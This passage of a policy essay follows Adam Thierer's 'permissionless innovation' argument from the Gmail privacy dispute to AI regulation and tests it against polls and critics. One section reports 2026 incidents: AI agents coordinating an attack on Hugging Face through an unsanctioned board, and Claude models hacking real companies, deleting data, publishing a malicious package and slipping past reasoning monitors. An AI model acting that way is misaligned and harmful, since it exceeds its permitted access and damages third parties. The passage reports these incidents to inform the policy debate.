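| Prohibition | Bans, censorship, suppression of a product | The April text, which would have barred matching advertisements to almost all incoming mail |
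| Anticipatory regulation | Licences, restrictive defaults and other controls set in advance | The May text, which allowed scanning but limited what Google could keep |
| Resiliency | Education, labelling, transparency, tools for users | EFF's advice to encrypt mail |
| Adaptation | Trial and error, experience, coping habits, social norms | Users growing accustomed to the advertisements |

Thierer uses the hammer as an example. Hammers smash fingers and have occasionally killed people, yet no government licenses them, and everyone expects owners to learn. Uranium is at the other extreme, and most governments do not let private citizens own it because it could cause too much destruction. Most disputes fall between the two, and Thierer would start with resiliency and adaptation in those cases. He accepts regulation or even prohibition in limited cases, when there is evidence of clear harm or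 market failure.

The uranium example matters for the later argument about AI because it shows that the theory always allowed for some precaution. Under the theory, the right response depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and whether people could recover from it. By that standard, an unwelcome advertisement beside an email is closer to the hammer than to uranium.

Thierer worked out the consequences for privacy in a second 2013 law review article, *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*. He compared privacy to happiness, which the Declaration of Independence gives Americans a right to pursue but does not promise them. Because people disagree about what privacy is, and information is hard to contain once it is out, he preferred to educate users, give them better tools and selectively enforce existing laws, such as those against fraud. He limited the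 argument to private companies, keeping the distinction he had drawn in 2004 between Google and the state.

### Gmail as a precedent, and "muddling through"

In March 2013 Thierer used Gmail to argue about Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera and display that had alarmed privacy writers before they went on sale. In Technology Liberation Front's *Who Really Believes in “Permissionless Innovation”?* (2013), he recommended doing nothing about Glass for the time being. "But we've been here before," he wrote, citing privacy panics from the camera in the late 1800s to Gmail. He said attitudes had adjusted quickly each time, although some complaints had survived.

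Thierer used the title phrase, "permissionless innovation", to name the opposite of precaution. It means that people may try out new technologies by default. Those who want a restriction have to show a concrete harm and explain why education, social pressure or existing law could not deal with it. Thierer accepted that society could move up the scale towards regulation if someone proved a real harm.

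Thierer returned to the process of adjustment in a June 2014 post for the Technology Liberation Front. The writer Joel Garreau had described two familiar stories about technology, one ending in heaven and one in hell, and a third in which people "muddle through" and shape their tools as they go. Thierer adopted the third. In his account, people take an active part in muddling through. They shame companies in public, develop manners for new devices and sometimes go to court. The process can also be unpleasant, and he admitted that as a very private person he disliked much of it himself.

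Thierer used photography as his example. In 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published what he calls the most important essay ever written on privacy law, in which they complained that instantaneous photographs had invaded private life. Cameras still became ordinary, and people developed rules of etiquette for using them.

The post also records an objection from Michael Sacasas, a critic of technology whom Thierer respects. Sacasas had told him that getting used to a change does not prove it was harmless. Thierer called this "undoubtedly true", but replied that people still adapt, that how they do so is worth studying, and that they may never agree on a standard for judging the result. The best they could hope for might be a rough truce along the lines of "something gained, something lost".

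This is a larger concession than its tone suggests. In 2011 Thierer had called the harms that critics predicted from Gmail "largely" phantom. If adaptation does not prove harmlessness, he cannot support that claim by pointing to Gmail's hundreds of millions of users and would need separate evidence about the harms. The concession does not weaken his prediction that fears will fade, because a fear can fade whether or not it was sound.

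### The privacy panic cycle

Two other policy analysts, Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn, drew a similar pattern as a curve. In the four stages of their "privacy panic cycle," fears about a technology start low, rise to a peak, decline, and give way to general acceptance. Thierer's 2011 cycle explains a scare by the kind of service that sets it off and the kind of people who object. The curve leaves out those details, so it can apply to almost any technology.

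That made it easy to extend to AI. A chart from 2017 placed AI in the stage of "rising panic". Placing a technology there implies a forecast that fear of it will peak and then decline, because the curve has no branch for a fear that turns out to be justified. The forecast's reliability depends on the past cases behind the curve.

### The move to AI

The same year, Thierer, Castillo O'Sullivan and Russell (2017) asked American policymakers to apply permissionless innovation to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, a paper for the Mercatus Center. They opposed proposals for a federal AI agency, a robotics commission and a certification process for new systems.

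The paper draws throughout on Thierer's theory of 2013 and 2014. It attributes much of the public's fear to films about killer robots, warns against basing policy on worst cases, and advises patience because it offers "an opportunity to see how societal attitudes toward new technologies evolve". Thierer had used exactly the same words about new technologies in general in his post on muddling through.

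The paper uses different historical cases, however, and mentions neither Gmail nor SB 1822. On jobs, it cites the Luddites, a fifteenth-century monk who attacked the printing press, and a 1963 cover of *Life* magazine that called automation a "point of no return for everybody". The authors write that critics always say this time is different, but that there are good reasons to believe people will "once again muddle through".

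Thierer and colleagues' main example on regulation is the internet of the 1990s. The Clinton administration left online business largely alone, while the European Union restricted the collection of personal data in 1995. Twenty years later, 11 of the top 20 internet companies were American and none came from the EU. Thierer and colleagues argue that the European rules held back businesses built on targeted advertising, the model that had made Google rich. This is the closest they come to discussing Gmail. The comparison is suggestive, but the two economies differed in many other ways, including attitudes to failure, a difference they also discuss.

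They also cite earlier Mercatus work on driverless cars to argue that delay is harmful. It estimated that if regulation slowed deployment by 5 percent, an additional 15,500 people would die on American roads over 31 years. With a 25 percent delay, the figure rises to 112,400 over 40 years. By 2017, the argument against precaution was therefore about preventing deaths, rather than keeping a free email service that people would have missed, as in 2004.

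The paper keeps two older limits on the argument. First, it distinguishes between companies and the state, and accepts more public oversight of software that helps police decide where to patrol or judges decide on sentences, because of its connection with government. Second, it keeps the uranium exception, now in a footnote, under which more regulation may be justified where a threat is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". That is a high bar, particularly the requirements that the threat be highly probable and immediate, since a catastrophe could be worth preventing even if it were unlikely or some years away.

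For everything else, they recommend voluntary codes, industry standards, existing law and, if things go wrong, remedies after the fact, including class actions. The years of litigation over Gmail would have been a good example of such remedies, but including them would have departed from Thierer's account in 2011 and 2013, in which the dispute ended once users reacted with indifference.

The authors expected most AI to remain "weak and highly specialized" for the next few decades, like the Siri of 2017. General-purpose language models made that forecast outdated within a few years. Thierer wrote a primer on fears of AI with Nirit Weiss-Blatt and Taylor Barkley in 2024 and continued to write and testify about AI policy in 2025 and 2026.

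### The argument in premises

Assembled from these texts, the argument that leads from Gmail to AI runs as follows:

1. New technologies regularly provoke intense fears, and advocates, the media, companies and politicians have reasons to inflate them.
2. Gmail was such a case. Critics predicted serious harm in 2004 and asked the authorities to step in.
3. The fear faded because people tried the service, valued it and adjusted their expectations of privacy.
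4. Had lawmakers acted on the fear at the outset, hundreds of millions of people would have lost a valuable service for the sake of largely hypothetical harms.
5. Fears of AI arise in the same way as these earlier fears, and people will adapt to AI as they adapted before.
6. Restriction in advance is justified only by a compelling case that a technology will do serious harm, and for AI in general nobody has made one.

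**Conclusion:** Fears of AI will probably fade too, and governments should meanwhile allow AI by default and deal with problems as they appear.

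## Does the Gmail case show that fears of AI will fade?

Thierer concludes from cases like Gmail that fear of AI will fade and that governments should not act on it in the meantime. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because people can stop worrying about a danger that still exists. The first conclusion also depends on how he chose his cases and how closely AI resembles them.

### The warnings that proved right

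Thierer's histories consist mostly of fears that look silly now. In the 2010 Technology Liberation Front post *Excellent Slate article on techno panics, fears of info overload*, he recommended Vaughan Bell's history of media scares from the printing press to Facebook, in which Bell stressed how similar each generation's worries were. He also admired the engineer Samuel Florman's 1976 list of complaints about technology, including that it had escaped human control. Thierer wrote on the same blog that critics still raise the same concerns "again and again". If critics raise the same concerns about every technology, those concerns are weak evidence about any particular technology.

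Malo Bourgon faced this argument when he testified to Canadian MPs. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In the exchange on openparliament.ca, he agreed that many people who had warned about earlier technologies were wrong about the effects, "but some of them were right sometimes". His example was nuclear weapons, which governments treat very differently from the internet. Nobody calls the fear of nuclear weapons a technopanic, so histories of technopanics leave it out. Counting only the cases in those histories will make nearly all fears look exaggerated, however many actually were.

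Hazlitt's *Digital Photos Won't Kill the Art Form* quotes the scholar Alan Jacobs, who goes further and calls past mistakes "an irrelevant datum" for judging today's fears. That seems too strong. If 95 percent of a fair sample of warnings turned out to be false, it would be reasonable to start out sceptical of the next one, but Thierer's histories are not a fair sample.

It is also hard to tell which faded fears were mistaken. The psychologist Amy Orben argued in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) that researchers start over with each new technology because they have no theory to carry forward from the last one, and that this slows policy. If she is right, a fear can pass before anyone finds out whether it was justified.

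Other fears faded because people acted on them. Writers who expect people to adapt to the internet often cite the camera, as Thierer does. In *The Wrong Way to Discuss New Technologies* (2013), Evgeny Morozov, a critic of Silicon Valley, suggested noise as a model instead. Early twentieth-century groups such as Britain's Anti-Noise League campaigned against the din of trams, factories and car horns. In 1934 Parliament required silencers on motor vehicles and banned horns at night in built-up areas. In New York, campaigners won quiet zones around hospitals and schools. Opponents of a similar campaign in Vienna had said people could get used to noise if they tried. Morozov grants that people did become more tolerant of it, but he thinks organised pressure and good policy achieved far more.

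Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes a similar point about railways in *History's message about regulating AI*, published by Brookings. An Ohio school board once called the steam railway "a device of Satan", which sounds funny now. But governments also regulated railway rates and worker safety, and Wheeler considers such rules crucial to limiting the harm from new technologies.

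Thierer has a fairly good answer on noise. His idea of muddling through includes public pressure and lawsuits, and he accepts regulation once someone has shown a real harm. Car horns were keeping people awake well before the 1934 law, so it was a remedy rather than a precaution. He can also accept the nuclear example, since he has always treated uranium as an exception. But then the dispute is about whether AI is more like a hammer or uranium, which a list of past panics cannot settle.

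### What the 2026 incidents add

Some uses of AI closely resemble Gmail's scanning. Gemini's reading of people's mail, for example, raises nearly the same questions about consent. The comparison is much weaker for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to the summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated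 from one another used the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models. The models were doing hacking exercises that required them to retrieve hidden text from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package on PyPI, a public site from which programmers download most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

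Like Ana, who wrote to a Gmail address without having accepted Google's terms, the owners of those systems were affected by the software of a company they had no agreement with. But Ana could avoid Gmail addresses, as EPIC advised, whereas the owners of the fifteen systems could not have known that a test was under way. Google could also stop scanning mail to target advertisements whenever it chose, and eventually did, while Anthropic did not know that its agents were attacking anyone.

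The incidents are weaker evidence about the worst case. The harm was limited, and Anthropic found that its models had stuck to their assigned tasks and had not tried to hide what they did. Bourgon fears a more extreme case, in which AI does the kind of thinking people do, becomes much smarter than they are, and can "automate the process of automation". If people lost control of such a system, they might not be able to regain it. The worst outcome predicted for Gmail, a lasting system of surveillance, would have been serious, but courts and legislatures could still have dismantled it.

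Thierer and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that critics always say this time is different. The incidents can be read as support for their view, as examples of trial and error working. Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argues in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that containment failed and that long-established security practice still decides the outcome. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. It told the affected parties, tightened its monitoring and tested newer models in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent.

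However, people can learn only from errors they notice. One of Anthropic's incidents took place in January 2026, but the company missed it in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts and did not find it until August. Its testing before release had not revealed the risk of behaviour this serious. The company also tried out new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated, a problem that better isolation would not fix.

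### When one true alarm outweighs many false ones

Suppose Thierer is right that most alarms about technology are false. A simple calculation shows why this does not settle what governments should do. **The numbers are invented for illustration.**

If 95 percent of alarms are false, and restricting a technology early does 1 unit of harm but halves the damage when the alarm is true, then early restriction prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × the damage on average. This outweighs the harm of restricting when the damage is greater than 40 units.

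| If the alarm is true | Damage | Average damage avoided by acting early | Cost of acting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest harm, mostly repairable | 10 | 0.25 | 1 | Wait |
| Severe, permanent harm | 1,000 | 25 | 1 | Restrict |

Both rows have the same share of false alarms. "Damage" means what remains after people have adapted and repaired what they can, so Thierer's argument is strong where people can adapt well. Advertisements beside an email belong in the first row, and a catastrophe from which nobody recovers belongs in the second.

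The calculation does not show that governments should restrict AI. If restriction does 30 units of harm instead of 1, waiting is better even in the second row, and Thierer can point to such harm, including the road deaths that his 2017 paper attributed to delays in driverless cars. Restrictions may also prevent much less than half the damage. Anyone can justify almost any rule by imagining a large enough disaster, so there is good reason to ask for evidence that the danger is real.

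Thierer's exception for serious harm, as the 2017 paper worded it, would rarely cover catastrophic AI risk, because the threat has to be "highly probable" and "immediate". The alarm in the second row has only a 5 percent chance of being true, so it fails the test, although acting on it would save 25 times what it costs. People who warn of an AI catastrophe usually describe a possible event some years away, so the default would still apply until the danger was close and highly probable.

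Thierer and his colleagues set the bar so high because they thought people were bad at forecasting both AI's progress and the crises it might cause. They recalled two "AI winters", in the 1970s and again a decade later, when funding collapsed after researchers had promised too much. That history is a good reason not to rely on forecasts, but forecasts can also underestimate progress, as theirs did.

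### Two forecasts that events overtook

The 2017 paper predicted that most AI would stay specialised for decades. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could not trade gold, and trading software could not recommend a Chinese restaurant. The paper contrasted such systems with a stronger kind of AI that "might perform competently in several different fields". General-purpose chatbots soon made the forecast out of date. By March 2026, Americans were using AI tools for research, writing, data analysis, medical advice and companionship, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

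This error matters for the policy argument because people adapt more easily to narrow tools than to general ones. A bad trading program can lose money, but it cannot register an email account and publish malicious software, as Mythos 5 did.

The second forecast, about fear of AI, came in December 2022 from David Moschella, a fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In his essay *Slow Progress Is Taking the Fear Out of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that "truly disruptive advances have yet to occur" and that machine intelligence surpassing humans was a very long way off, if it ever came. He listed twelve fears, from job losses to rogue systems, and argued that each became less frightening when its effects were spread over many years. For instance, people could wait and see how jobs changed, and engineers could correct biased data.

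OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

Moschella's reasoning has held up better than his forecast. He said there was no need to slow down "given today's manageable rate of change", so his argument depended on the pace of change. Wheeler noted that the spindle, a key invention of the first Industrial Revolution, took almost 120 years to spread beyond Europe, which gave societies time to adjust. If societies need time to adapt, fast progress weakens the case for relying on adaptation.

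### AI use and worry since 2023

Thierer's cycle implies that worry should decline as people get used to a technology. American polls now cover enough years for a first test. The share of workers who used AI in their jobs at least occasionally rose from 21 percent in 2023 (O'Brien and Sanders, *How Americans are using AI at work*, 2026) to 45 percent in the third quarter of 2025 (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*) and 53 percent by August 2026, according to Gallup. The table compares these figures with responses to Pew's question about concern and a question about harm from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

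| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who use AI in their job at least a few times a year (Gallup) | 21% | 45% | 53% |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Adults who think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | 31% | 39% |

Use of AI more than doubled over the three years, while worry ended about where it began. Answers to Gallup's question about harm improved until 2025, which seemed to support Thierer, but the improvement had almost disappeared a year later. Use and worry both rose in the most recent year. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 percent between April 2025 and March 2026, while the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent.

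Familiarity does not seem to be reassuring people either. In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. The more knowledgeable group was also more likely to be very excited about AI, so knowledge may go with stronger opinions. Gallup reports that people who often use AI at work are twice as likely as others to fear losing their jobs to it, although this may be because their jobs are the most exposed. Among adults under 30, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 30 percent in 2023 to 47 percent in 2026.

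These people have not rejected the technology. Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). The public is closer to wanting AI kept under control. In an October 2026 poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026), and eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping it under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

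In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned, the largest number in the recent polls. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. But the question's wording invites agreement, and one poll cannot show a trend. Roser's broader finding is better supported. He compared five surveys with random samples and different questions, and in each of them more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

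Thierer could reply that four years is too short. His prediction has no deadline, so no poll can refute it, but in 2011 he said that norms usually adjust "quite quickly". The polls cast further doubt on his use of Gmail's popularity as evidence that people had accepted scanning. By that measure Americans have accepted AI too, yet about half of them are more worried than excited. Many Gmail users may have felt the same way about scanning.

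### The best case for Thierer's view

Some specific fears about AI have faded. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Fear of automation is older. President Kennedy called the displacement of workers by machines "the major domestic challenge of the '60s", but mass unemployment did not follow. Wheeler adds that cash machines replaced bank tellers, but that banks used the savings to open branches and ended up employing more people.

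Early rules can also do harm when legislators do not yet understand what they are regulating. Figueroa's April text would have covered automatic replies as well as advertising. In 2017 Thierer and his co-authors made a similar point about a White House proposal to require "equal opportunity by design" in data systems, warning that it could block tools that might reduce inequality if developers repeatedly needed permission from regulators. This is an argument for careful drafting, and for waiting when the harm can be repaired. It is a weaker argument against narrow rules, such as a requirement to isolate dangerous tests from the internet.

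*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the most developed argument for treating AI like earlier technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model doing well in a test and someone making a useful product from it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, which is close to one of Thierer's four responses.

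This is better support for Thierer's policy than Gmail is, because Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how AI develops and spreads, not from how people reacted to other inventions. But a review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against harms AI is already causing, such as deepfakes. The 2026 incidents show another limit. Slow adoption gives people time to adjust to products, but the agents broke into outside systems during the developers' own tests, and one of Anthropic's models was an internal research system that the public could not use.
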